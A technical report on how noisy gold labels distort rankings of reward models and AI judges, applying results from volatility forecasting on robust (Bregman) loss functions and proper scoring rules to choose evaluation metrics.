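# Ranking reward models and AI judges when the gold labels are themselves noisy

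## What is being ranked, and how the labels go wrong

Reward models and AI judges are AI systems that grade the output of other AI systems. A reward model gives a response a single number for how good or how preferred it is. An AI judge is a language model that follows written instructions to grade a response, pick the better of two, or put it in a category. Developers use both to train new systems and to compare finished ones, so they need to know which grader to trust. They usually test graders on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items, each with a gold label that the benchmark's makers treat as the right answer. The grader that matches the gold labels most closely ranks first.

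Gold labels contain mistakes, and on some items reasonable people disagree. If a judge matches 80% of the labels, either the judge or the labels could be wrong on the other 20%. Which scores still rank judges correctly when the labels are faulty, and under which kinds of fault? How much of a judge's apparent unreliability comes from the labels?

### How a benchmark ranks judges and reward models

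Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one recorded as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes the standard training method, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The probability that response A beats response B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the two responses' scores. Training minimizes log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. An AI judge needs no such training, but it acts as the reward model when its verdicts steer reinforcement learning, as Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) note in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a study of judges that check citations.

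The first RewardBench, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes it, counts a preference pair as correct if the reward model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Pairwise accuracy is the proportion of correct pairs, and random guessing would get about 50%.

Evaluators usually score judges that give verdicts by exact match, the proportion of items on which verdict and label coincide. When several people have rated each item, evaluators commonly merge the ratings into one gold label, for example by majority vote, and measure agreement with that. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe and criticise this practice in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Graded ratings need a different measure, such as correlation. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz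 and colleagues (2025) correlated the scores of 54 judges with the average of three expert ratings on 1,994 answers. They added kappa as a second test because correlation is unaffected by a constant offset, so a judge that marks every answer a fixed amount too low can still correlate perfectly with the experts.

A judge's rank can depend a good deal on the labels. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels record the preferences of human experts, and on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

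### Facts and shares

A label stands in for a target. The target may be a fact, such as which of two answers to a physics problem is correct, or the fraction of some population that prefers answer A. Test suites often include both kinds of label. For example, PPE, one of the benchmarks in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), combines 16,038 preference pairs with a separate test of objective correctness.

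The same label can be a good measure of how many users prefer an answer and a bad measure of whether that answer is correct. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A, mostly because it is longer, but answer B is correct. A randomly chosen user votes for A with probability 0.6, so the vote is an unbiased estimate of the share of users who prefer A, but it picks the wrong answer 60% of the time. Taking a majority vote makes this error more likely. A majority of three picks A with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and a majority of a thousand picks A almost every time. The majority vote is also a biased estimate of the share, since it turns a 60–40 split into a win for A. Majority voting does help when the label is meant to measure a fact and each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

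A similar case occurs in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared pairwise preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate ratings of safety-critical quality. Winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, and answers with higher preference scores tended to have lower safety-critical ratings, for both short and long case descriptions. A benchmark built on those votes would measure what raters like, and would mislead a developer who used it to judge which answers are safe.

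Whether a voting quirk counts as error therefore depends on the target. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-laden answers may win votes even when their information is no better. It attributes many of these effects to tendencies in human judgment, not to annotation errors. For someone measuring what the site's users prefer, those votes are correct. A share also needs a named population. Guerdan and colleagues give all users in a region and licensed radiologists as examples, and there is no reason to expect the two groups to vote alike.

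### Five ways for a label to differ from the truth

Take labels with two values, yes and no, where "yes" might mean "answer A is better" or "this citation supports the claim".

*Uniform flips* are the simplest error. Every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, regardless of the item, the true answer or the judge. For example, a labelling tool might swap the left and right answers in a random 5% of records. This model is the easiest to analyse and probably the least realistic. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces it to Angluin and Laird in 1988, under the name random classification noise.

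*Class-dependent error* occurs at one rate, e1, for items whose true answer is yes and at another, e0, for items whose true answer is no. A strict grader produces this kind of error. In tests by Leung and colleagues, eight AI judges wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that supported their claims. If a team used the strictest judge's verdicts as gold labels, e1 would be near 0.47, regardless of e0. Diochnos notes that theory usually requires only that e1 and e0 add up to less than one, so one of them may exceed a half.

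*Item-dependent error* is more likely on some items than on others, even within a class. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, AI judges rejected about 5% of the answers that humans had labelled simply correct, but 25–29% of those that were valid alternatives to the expected answer. The judges should have accepted all of these answers, so no single e1 describes their errors.

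Labeling errors also tend to fall on borderline items. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether chatbots give in to attacks on what they know, and had humans check the AI judge's labels. On 30 items that two people rated, the humans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.395, no better than the 0.405 to 0.469 between human and judge. That sample is small, but on a larger set of 152 items, most of the judge's disagreements with the human labels were near the boundary of partial capitulation, where one would expect people to be unsure.

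Response length can also cause labeling errors. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) searched Anthropic's preference data for labels that seemed to reward length, by estimating how much each training example affects the trained model. In the 100 most suspect pairs, the chosen response often contained factual errors where the rejected one was more accurate. Benchmark construction rules can introduce the opposite error by favoring responses that are too short. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found items in the benchmark RM-Bench that pair a deliberately terse "correct" response with a detailed one containing an inserted flaw, and sometimes the terseness was a bigger problem than the flaw.

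*Shared error* occurs when a judge tends to make the same mistake as the label, and so earns credit for being wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents this in models that grade other models. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. Gold labels that come from a language model can cause the same problem, because language models' mistakes overlap. In a bank of ten AI judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of two judges, which made the ten worth roughly 3.5 independent ones. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors.

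The citation benchmark of Leung and colleagues shows how hard shared error can be to rule out. Six AI judges drafted its gold labels, a human reviewed them all, and two of the six were later among the eight judges ranked on the benchmark. Of those two, GPT-5-mini ranked first on source relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on factual support. Leung and colleagues argue that the overlap does not drive their findings on cost and quality, and point to the 378 decisions on which the drafting judges split and a human settled the label. On those decisions, GPT-5-mini kept its lead on relevance, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell behind GPT-5.4-mini on factual support. Its original lead was within the margin of error, so the change proves little either way. In a starker case, Land and Bikel found that one reward model agreed with labels they had flagged as wrong far more often than other reward models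 did. They could not tell whether the benchmark had leaked into the model's training data or the model's developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

The remaining possibility is *real disagreement*, which is not error. *EVADE* (2025) uses the term human label variation for annotators giving different but plausible labels to the same item. Guerdan and colleagues split the variation in human ratings into three parts. First, raters interpret the task differently, so one finds a long answer helpful and another finds it tiresome. Second, raters lapse in attention. Third, raters who think both yes and no are reasonable have to pick one, because the form allows only one. Only the lapses in attention are mistakes in the ordinary sense. When the target is the share of raters who give each answer, the differences in interpretation are the thing to measure, so *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM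 Judges Worth?* (2026) compares judges with the whole distribution of human answers instead of trying to recover one true label.

How errors are distributed across labels can matter more than how many there are. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a small classifier on labels written by a language model, then estimated the harm from corrupting 3.5% of the training labels. Symmetric errors lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, while errors that swapped a label for one easily confused with it lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points. These labels were used for training, not ranking, so the effect sizes do not transfer to ranking, but the error rate alone is clearly not enough to predict the damage.

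### Level, gap and order

Label error can distort the level, the gap and the order in a ranking. The level is a judge's score, which matters when deciding whether the judge is good enough to use. The gap is the difference between two judges' scores, which matters when the better judge costs more. The order is which judge comes first.

Uniform flips show how the three come apart. Let a judge be right with probability a, and let the label be wrong with probability ε, independently of the judge. Verdict and label match when both are right or, since there are only two values, when both are wrong:

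measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

Diochnos gives the same identity in terms of error rates. With ε = 0.2, a judge with 90% true accuracy scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%, and a judge with 80% scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the order stays the same. A perfect judge would score only 80%, so a score in the seventies on such a benchmark is hard to interpret without an estimate of ε.

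The order holds for every ε below one half, but it gets harder to detect as ε rises. At ε = 0.4 the same two judges measure 58% and 56%, and a modest test set could easily rank them in the wrong order. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and above it the ranking reverses.

All of this assumes that the judge and the labels err independently. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) states the assumption formally: given the truth, the judge's verdict and the human label must be unrelated. Let w be the proportion of items on which judge and label are both wrong. Measured accuracy is then a − ε + 2w, which reduces to the earlier formula when w = (1 − a)ε, the overlap expected by chance. For the 80% judge at ε = 0.2, chance gives w = 0.04 and a score of 68%. If the overlap rises to 0.07, that judge scores 74%, the same as the 90% judge, whose errors are still independent.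 With any more overlap, the worse judge ranks higher. At the extreme, a judge that errs on exactly the mislabelled items scores 100%.

The formula also limits how much uniform flips can explain. Across the 21 judges tested by Norman and colleagues, exact match ranged from 64.5% to 96.4% on JudgeBench but only from 78.8% to 85.1% on MT-Bench, and they attribute the narrower range to MT-Bench's preference-style labels. If the judges' true accuracies were spread equally widely on both sets, shrinking the spread from 31.9 points to 6.3 would take an ε of about 0.4, and then no judge could score above 60%. The best score of 85.1% caps ε at about 0.15, which would still leave a spread of about 22 points. So either the judges are closer in accuracy on MT-Bench's items, or its label errors are less uniform than the formula assumes.

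Econometricians had already met a form of this problem in ranking forecasts of stock volatility. The variance of a stock's return on a given day can't be observed, even afterwards, so forecasters use a noisy proxy such as the day's squared return, whose average equals the true variance given the information available beforehand. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, worked out which loss functions guarantee that ranking forecasts against the proxy gives the same order as ranking them against the true variance. Even with those functions, the expected loss is higher when measured against the proxy. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, also separated the gap from the order, using economic growth as the mismeasured target. Neither paper concerns AI judges, and applying their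 results here is an inference that depends on the proxy being right on average. A randomly chosen user's vote meets that condition when the target is a share of users. A flipped label doesn't meet it when the target is a fact. At ε = 0.2, the label averages 0.8 where the truth is 1, and 0.2 where the truth is 0. Uniform flips still preserve the order of accuracies because of the algebra above, even though such labels fail Patton's condition.

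## Which loss functions keep the ranking right: the theory from volatility forecasting

In the 1990s many financial economists doubted that volatility models had much practical use. These models forecast the variance of an asset's next return, a measure of how widely the return is likely to swing. They fitted past data well, but their forecasts seemed to explain very little of the volatility that followed. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, traced most of this apparent failure to the way researchers measured that volatility.

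Andersen and Bollerslev fitted a standard model, GARCH(1,1), to five years of daily exchange rates for the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar. The model updates its forecast each day from its previous forecast and the latest squared return. They compared its forecasts with the squared returns of the following 260 trading days. The forecasts explained 4.7% of the variation (R²) in squared returns for the mark and 2.6% for the yen.

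A squared return is an estimate of the variance that is right on average but extremely noisy. The day's return is r = σz, where σ² is the true variance and z is a random draw with mean zero and variance one, so the squared return is σ²z², which averages σ². If z is normally distributed, z² is below about 0.45 half the time, so on half of all days the squared return is less than half the true variance. Andersen and Bollerslev calculated that even if their model were exactly right, its R² in predicting squared returns would be only 6.4% for the mark and 9.6% for the yen.

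A better measure is realised variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day. Currencies trade around the clock, so each day has 288 five-minute returns. In simulations based on the mark estimates, the same forecasts had an R² of 6.3% against daily squared returns and 48.3% against five-minute realised variance. When Andersen and Bollerslev used intraday returns from the actual exchange rates, the forecasts also explained about half the variation.

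In the simulation, the true daily variance had a variance of 0.166 across days, and the squared return, as an estimate of it, had a mean squared error of 1.138. True variance therefore accounted for 0.166/(0.166 + 1.138), or 12.7%, of the variation in squared returns. The forecasts would have had an R² of 49.5% against the true variance, so their R² against squared returns was 12.7% of that, or 6.3%.

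Noise in the measurement shrinks every forecast's R² by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking. Because the noise is uncorrelated with anything known beforehand, including the forecasts, it leaves the covariance between forecast and measurement unchanged. It only raises the variance of the measurement, which is the same for all forecasts. Patton credits this result to Meddahi (2001). By the same algebra, noisy human ratings should not change a ranking of AI judges by correlation, the measure that Han and colleagues used. This extension to AI judges is an inference, and it holds only if the rating errors average zero whatever the item and whatever scores the judges gave, which would not be the case if raters favoured long answers.

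### How the wrong forecast can win

Hansen and Lunde (2006), in *Consistent ranking of volatility models*, showed that a noisy proxy can also reverse the order. Under some loss functions, the probability that an inferior model ranks first approaches one as the sample grows. This happens because the average loss over many days converges to its expected value, and the noise can make that expected value lower for the worse model. The R² above has this defect if the regression uses the logarithms of the squared return and the forecast.

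Patton analyzed another loss function that looks just as harmless. Many researchers worried that a few days of extreme returns would dominate a comparison based on squared error, so they compared standard deviations instead of variances, using the loss (|r| − √h)², where r is the day's return and h is the variance forecast.

Suppose returns are normal and the true variance is 1. The average of |r| is then √(2/π), or about 0.80. Expected squared error is lowest when √h equals this average, so a forecast of h ≈ 0.64 scores best, ahead of the correct forecast of h = 1.

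The expected loss is 0.363 for the low forecast and 0.404 for the perfect one, so the low forecast's loss is lower by 0.041. Against the true standard deviation of 1, the perfect forecast would have zero loss and the low one's would be higher by the same amount, (1 − 0.80)², or about 0.041. The noise reverses the ranking because the squared return is an unbiased measure of the variance, but its square root is a biased measure of the standard deviation, averaging 0.80 instead of 1.

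Ordinary squared error on the variances, (r² − h)², gives the right order. The perfect forecast has an expected loss of 2.00 and the low one 2.13. They would score 0 and 0.13 against the true variance. The noise adds 2 to both losses, so the gap between them remains 0.13.

Tests of a single forecast can go wrong in a similar way. A common test is to regress the outcome on the forecast and check whether the slope is 1. Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, showed that with |r| as the outcome and √h as the forecast, a perfect forecast has a slope of 0.80 when returns are normally distributed, so with enough data the test will almost certainly reject it.

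### The form of a robust loss

Patton calls a loss function robust if it ranks any two forecasts the same way on every conditionally unbiased proxy as on the true variance. A proxy is conditionally unbiased if it is right on average, given what was known beforehand. In statistics, "robust" also means insensitive to extreme observations, and Patton notes that a loss function that ranks forecasts correctly on noisy proxies will generally be sensitive to such observations.

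Let x be a forecast and Y the outcome. Under some smoothness conditions, Patton proved that a loss is robust if and only if it has the form

L(Y, x) = φ(x) + φ′(x)(Y − x) + a(Y).

Here φ is a strictly concave function, φ′ is its slope, and a(Y) can be any function of the outcome Y alone. Losses of this kind are called Bregman losses. The first two terms give the height at Y of the tangent line to φ at the forecast x. A strictly concave curve lies below each of its tangent lines except at the point where they touch, so this height, and therefore the loss, is lowest when the forecast equals the outcome.

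Choosing φ(x) = −x² and a(Y) = Y² gives squared error, (Y − x)². Choosing φ(x) = log x gives QLIKE, the other standard loss in volatility forecasting, which is log x + Y/x apart from a constant. φ must be concave for the formula to give a loss. Hoga and Dimitriadis print it with a convex φ, which gives a score where higher is better, such as minus squared error.

The proof that such losses are robust takes a few lines. Subtract the loss of forecast x₂ from the loss of forecast x₁:

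L(Y, x₁) − L(Y, x₂) = [φ(x₁) − φ′(x₁)x₁ − φ(x₂) + φ′(x₂)x₂] + [φ′(x₁) − φ′(x₂)]Y.

The term a(Y) has cancelled. Both brackets contain only the forecasts, so they are fixed before the outcome is known, and Y appears only multiplied by a fixed number. The expected difference therefore depends only on the average of Y. An unbiased proxy has the same average as the truth, so replacing Y with the proxy does not change the expected difference.

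Other losses can get the ranking wrong because the difference between two forecasts' losses curves as Y changes. Spreading Y out around the same average then changes the average difference, by an amount that depends on how noisy the proxy is. Hansen and Lunde had already found that a loss is robust if its curvature in Y, the second derivative of L with respect to Y, does not depend on the forecast. The curvature then cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

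Patton showed which losses are robust. When forecasts are scored against the true variance, the best forecast is the true variance. A robust loss must keep it the best forecast when any unbiased proxy is used instead, however the proxy is distributed. The slope of the loss with respect to the forecast must therefore equal (Y − x) times some function of the forecast, and integrating that slope gives the formula above.

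Patton also showed the direction of the bias under the other losses. If a loss's curvature in the outcome increases with the forecast, noise adds more to the loss of high forecasts, so the forecast that looks best is too low. If the curvature decreases, the forecast that looks best is too high.

Laurent, Rombouts and Violante (2013), in *On loss functions and ranking forecasting performances of multivariate volatility models*, extended the result to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the variances and covariances of all the assets in a portfolio. The losses that keep the ranking right are again of the Bregman type. In an earlier working version (2009), they sorted commonly used losses by whether they keep the ranking right. The sum of squared differences between the forecast and true covariance matrices does, even if the forecaster weights some entries more heavily than others,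 but the sum of absolute differences doesn't.

### The gap survives as well as the order

In the proof, the expected gap between two forecasts stays the same size, which is more than Patton's definition requires. Hoga and Dimitriadis call this stronger property exact robustness and Patton's property ordering robustness. In principle, a loss could rank every pair of forecasts correctly but shrink a large gap to a tiny one, which would make it hard to tell from limited data which forecast was better.

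Hoga and Dimitriadis proved that this can't happen with unbiased proxies. Their theorem shows that the two properties coincide for any loss whose expected value is lowest only at the target. Exact robustness implies ordering robustness because equal gaps have the same sign. Conversely, if a loss always keeps the order, the best forecast of the truth must also be the best forecast of every unbiased proxy. Those proxies can differ in every respect except their mean, so the best forecast can depend only on the mean. Losses for which the best forecast is always the mean have the Bregman form, and the linear formula then makes the gaps equal.

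Accuracy under uniform flips keeps the order and shrinks the gap, but it is no counterexample, because flipped labels are biased.

### Why medians don't qualify

Patton and Laurent et al. each took the target to be a variance, which is the mean of the squared return. Hoga and Dimitriadis allowed the target to be another feature of the distribution, such as the median, and found that the mean is the only target for which an unbiased proxy always preserves the ranking.

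A small invented example shows what goes wrong with medians. Suppose the true value is 10, and the proxy reads 9 with probability 0.9 and 19 with probability 0.1. The proxy's average is 8.1 + 1.9 = 10, so it is unbiased. One forecaster says 10 and another says 9. Under absolute error, |Y − x|, the expected losses are

- 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 for the forecaster who says 10
- 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 for the forecaster who says 9.

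The wrong forecaster wins because expected absolute error is lowest at the median, and the proxy's median is 9. Under squared error, the right forecaster wins with an expected loss of 9, compared with 10 for the wrong one. This gap of 1 is the same as it would be if the forecasts were scored against the truth.

Hoga and Dimitriadis showed that a proxy must have the same distribution as the truth to protect every comparison of median forecasts, so having the right median is not enough. The same is true for forecasts of any other quantile. For one particular pair of forecasts, the two distributions need to agree only in the range between the two forecasts, so errors far out in the tails don't distort a comparison of two median forecasts.

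The distortion from a noisy target can be small. In one simulation, Hoga and Dimitriadis used a symmetric distribution, so that the mean and median were the same and absolute error was a reasonable choice, and set two forecasts to tie exactly under that loss. They then added noise with half the variance of the target. This broke the tie, but the expected gap was only 0.005, and they used samples of 5,000 to 20,000 observations to make its effect visible. Statistical tests rejected the tie too often, and more so as the sample grew. Hoga and Dimitriadis advise extreme caution about published comparisons of inflation and growth forecasts that rely on absolute error.

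Forecasts of a whole distribution have the same weakness. Noise usually makes the proxy more spread out than the truth. Hoga and Dimitriadis studied a popular score for these forecasts, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted distribution and the outcome. When the outcome is a noisy proxy, a perfect forecast of the proxy's distribution beats a perfect forecast of the true distribution. An AI judge that predicts the spread of a group's ratings on a continuous scale could likewise lose to a judge that also predicts the spread of the raters' errors.

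Holzmann and Klar (2022), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, extended the result from means to any target that is the average of some function of the outcome, and to ratios of such averages. The proxy then has to be unbiased for that function rather than for the outcome itself. For example, the averages of the third and fourth powers of a return describe how lopsided and how prone to extremes the returns are, and forecasts of those averages can be compared using proxies for the powers.

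The extension is useful for graded ratings. If people rate answers from 1 to 5, the share who give at least a 4 is the mean of a variable that equals 1 for ratings of 4 or 5 and 0 otherwise. Squared error can therefore rank judges by how well they predict that share, provided that the ratings in the test are unbiased for it. The theorem does not cover judges that predict the median rating, because the median is not a mean.

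### How far the common losses go wrong

Patton calculated which forecast looks best under each of nine losses that researchers had used to compare volatility models. The table shows each forecast as a multiple of the true variance, so 1.00 is correct. Y is the proxy, x is the forecast, and "abs" is absolute value. The fat-tailed column uses a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which produces extreme returns more often than the normal distribution. The last two columns use realised variance from a trading day on the New York Stock Exchange, with normal returns.

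| Loss | Formula | Squared return, normal | Squared return, fat-tailed | 13 half-hour returns | 78 five-minute returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (Y − x)² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QLIKE | log x + Y/x | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error on logs | (log Y − log x)² | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Squared error on standard deviations | (√Y − √x)² | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
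| Proportional squared error | (Y/x − 1)² | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Absolute error, on variances, logs or standard deviations | abs(Y − x), and the same with logs or roots | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Proportional absolute error | abs(Y/x − 1) | 2.36 | 2.73 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

With daily squared returns and a normal distribution, the forecast that scores best ranges from 28% of the true variance to three times the true variance, depending on the loss function. The true variance scores best only under squared error and QLIKE. Fat tails make the other losses less accurate, even though researchers had adopted several of them to cope with extreme returns.

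The table also explains why older studies that compared volatility models under several losses kept finding that the winner changed with the loss. Proportional squared error favors forecasts three times the true value, while absolute error favors forecasts less than half the true value, so the best-scoring model would often differ between the two even if one model were perfect.

A more precise proxy removes most of the distortion. With 78 five-minute returns, the best forecast under every loss in the table is within 3% of the truth. Even a suitably scaled version of the day's price range (its highest price minus its lowest) moves the best forecast under squared error on standard deviations from 0.64 to 0.92 times the truth, about as much as six intraday returns would.

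These figures assume that volatility is constant within the day and that prices never jump. Patton reports much larger biases in simulations he ran with Sheppard, where two separate random processes drove volatility. Most assets also lack reliable five-minute data. For AI judges, having more ratings per item is like having more intraday returns, but many benchmarks have only one rating per item.

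### Robust losses can disagree with each other

Patton compared two simple forecasts of the variance of IBM's daily return over 2,500 trading days from 1994 to 2003. One was the average squared return over the previous 60 days. The other, RiskMetrics, also averages past squared returns but gives recent days more weight. Under QLIKE, RiskMetrics was better, and the difference was statistically significant with each of three intraday proxies. Under squared error, the 60-day average was slightly better with all four proxies Patton tried, but the difference was never statistically significant.

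Both losses are robust, but they can still rank imperfect forecasts differently, even when there is no noise. Robustness guarantees only that the true variance will beat any other forecast and that each loss will rank two imperfect forecasts as it would if computed with the true variance.

In this example, the true variance is known to be 1 on the first day and 10 on the second. Forecaster A predicts 1 and 13, and forecaster B predicts 3 and 10. Their total squared errors are 9 and 4, so B wins. Under QLIKE, after subtracting the score of a perfect forecast, the loss for each day is Y/x − log(Y/x) − 1, where Y is the true variance and x is the forecast. The totals are 0.03 for A and 0.43 for B, so A wins. The rankings differ because squared error depends on the absolute size of a miss, and A missed by 3 while B missed by 2. QLIKE depends on the ratio of outcome to forecast, and B's first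 forecast was wrong by a factor of three.

Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, show that two robust losses can produce completely contradictory rankings. They argue against the common practice of using only robust losses and propose alternatives derived from likelihood functions based on heavy-tailed distributions. These alternatives are less sensitive to extreme observations but not exactly robust to noise in the proxy.

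Their finding does not contradict Patton's theorem, which compares a loss on the proxy with the same loss on the truth. Laurent and colleagues call a ranking consistent if it is the same on the proxy as on the truth, and invariant if it is the same under every loss. The theorem guarantees only consistency, so whoever compares forecasts still has to decide which mistakes matter most. If they choose the loss poorly, the proxy will still give the same ranking as the truth, but that ranking will give weight to the wrong mistakes. Similarly, two sound scores may put different AI judges first even on perfect labels, so a disagreement between the scores is not evidence of label error.

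To help with the choice, Patton shows that squared error is the only robust loss that depends solely on the forecast error Y − x, and that QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on the ratio Y/x. Under either loss, the ranking of forecasts stays the same if the data are rescaled, for example from decimals to percentages. Under other robust losses the ranking may change, and Patton gives an example in which doubling every number reverses the order of two imperfect forecasts, although the true variance would still beat both.

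### Forecasts that keep their order anyway

A loss must have the Bregman form to guarantee the correct ranking for every pair of forecasts and every unbiased proxy. A loss without this form may still rank a particular pair correctly.

For example, if the true variance is 1 and returns are normal, squared error on standard deviations ranks forecasts by how close their standard deviation is to 0.80. The perfect forecast has a standard deviation of 1, which is 0.20 away, so any forecast with a standard deviation between 0.60 and 1 beats it. A forecast of half the true variance (standard deviation 0.71) therefore beats the perfect forecast, but a forecast of 30% of the true variance (standard deviation 0.55) loses to it. Any forecast above the true variance also loses, as it should.

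*Rank-invariance conditions for the comparison of volatility forecasts* (Palandri, 2022) turns this observation into general conditions. Three set bounds on how far apart two forecasts must be for measurement error not to change their ranking. A fourth identifies combinations of model, estimation method and loss for which the error's effects on the ranking cancel out. More losses are therefore usable than Patton's theorem suggests, at least for anyone who knows enough about the forecasts and the noise to check the conditions.

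Laurent and colleagues reached a similar view through simulation. With a sufficiently good proxy, losses without the Bregman form still ranked the models correctly, but the closer the models were, the more precise the proxy had to be. When they compared 16 models on three exchange rates, combining an unsuitable loss with a poor proxy severely biased the ranking, placing inferior models above ones that a more precise proxy ranked higher.

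In Patton and Sheppard's simulations, however, losses without the Bregman form could produce perverse rankings even when the proxy was accurate. The two sets of findings are compatible, since how accurate a proxy needs to be depends on how close the forecasts are. A robust loss is the safer choice for ranking AI judges, because we seldom know in advance how far apart they are, and those at the top of a leaderboard tend to be close together.

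### What the proxy has to satisfy

The theorems assume that the proxy is unbiased. If it is too high by b on average, the linear formula implies that the expected gap between the losses of x₁ and x₂ changes by [φ′(x₁) − φ′(x₂)]b. For squared error, the change is 2(x₂ − x₁)b, which favours the higher forecast.

Suppose 50% of users prefer answer A to a shorter answer B, but 60% of the raters hired for a benchmark choose A because they like long answers more than most users do. One judge predicts 50% and another predicts 60%. Against the true share, their squared errors are 0 and 0.01. Against single votes from the hired raters, their expected squared errors are 0.25 and 0.24. The benchmark therefore favors the less accurate judge by 0.01, and collecting more votes from the same raters would only confirm this ranking.

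The benchmark votes in this example are also yes-or-no outcomes, whereas Patton's proof assumes a continuous proxy. Patton notes that discrete proxies may need a different proof. This gap affects only the claim that no other losses are robust. The argument that Bregman losses keep the order uses only averages, so it works for votes as well as for stock returns.

Checking for bias is hard because nobody observes the truth. Hoga and Dimitriadis had six measures of US economic growth and could not test whether any of them was unbiased, so they tested whether the differences between them were predictable. If two measures are both unbiased, the difference between them should average zero whatever was known beforehand. Of 75 such tests, two failed at the 5% level, fewer than the three or four expected by chance.

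The check would not detect a bias common to all six measures. Hoga and Dimitriadis think such a bias is unlikely because the measures rest on different methods, although four of the six are successive releases of the same series. The check would be even weaker for a benchmark whose raters all came from one pool. If they all favoured longer answers to the same degree, their votes would show no predictable differences, and the benchmark would pass despite the bias.

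## Judges that report probabilities: when squared error and log loss rank correctly, and when they do not

Some AI judges give a probability with their verdict, such as 0.9 that answer A is better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) required probabilities from fifteen language-model judges so that they could accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to an expensive judge. Reward models also provide a probability for every pair of answers, through the Bradley–Terry formula. Anyone who relies on these probabilities needs a score that measures them as well as the verdicts.

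Let p be the probability a judge gives to "yes", and let the label y be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Squared error is (p − y)², also called the Brier score. Log loss is −log p if the label is yes and −log(1 − p) if it is no. Both are proper scoring rules, so a judge gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Both are also Bregman losses, so they rank judges correctly whenever the label is an unbiased proxy for the target, which depends on what the target is.

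### Single votes as a measure of a share

Suppose the target is the share q of users who prefer answer A. A randomly drawn user's vote is an unbiased proxy for q, and a judge's expected Brier score against it is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same for every judge, so with enough items, squared error against one vote per item ranks judges by their average squared distance from the true shares. Log loss behaves the same way because its expected value is an amount fixed by q plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far p is from q.

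Absolute error, |p − y|, can rank judges in the wrong order when y is a single vote. Its expected value is q + (1 − 2q)p, which is linear in p, so the minimum is always at 0 or 1. If 60% of users prefer A (q = 0.60), a judge that reports 0.60 has an expected absolute error of 0.48, and a judge that reports 1.00 has 0.40. Measured against the 60% share itself, their errors would be 0 and 0.40, so scoring against votes reverses the order. Squared error on the same votes gives 0.24 and 0.40, which keeps the correct order. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, give the general rule that a forecaster minimizes expected absolute error by rounding any probability of at least one half up to 1 and any lower one down to 0.

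As in volatility forecasting, two sound losses can rank imperfect judges differently, even on perfect data. If the true share is 0.95, a report of 0.999 is closer than 0.88 by squared distance (0.0024 against 0.0049) but further away by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.148 against 0.029), because log loss heavily penalizes a report that gives the other answer almost no probability. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives an example in which two proper scores rank a pair of forecasts in opposite orders and a third rates them equal.

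### Flipped labels reward hedging

The theorem does not apply when the target is a fact, such as whether a citation supports a claim, and each label is wrong with probability ε. The label is then biased, as in the uniform-flip example at ε = 0.2.

Write S(p, y) for the score of report p when the true answer is y. The label matches the true answer with probability 1 − ε, so the expected score on the noisy label is (1 − ε)S(p, y) + εS(p, 1 − y). Since S(p, 1 − y) is the sum S(p, 1) + S(p, 0) minus S(p, y), this equals

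(1 − 2ε)S(p, y) + ε[S(p, 1) + S(p, 0)].

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) uses the same rearrangement to study how classifiers learn from bad labels. This report extends it to ranking judges, which requires label flips to be independent of the probabilities the judge reports.

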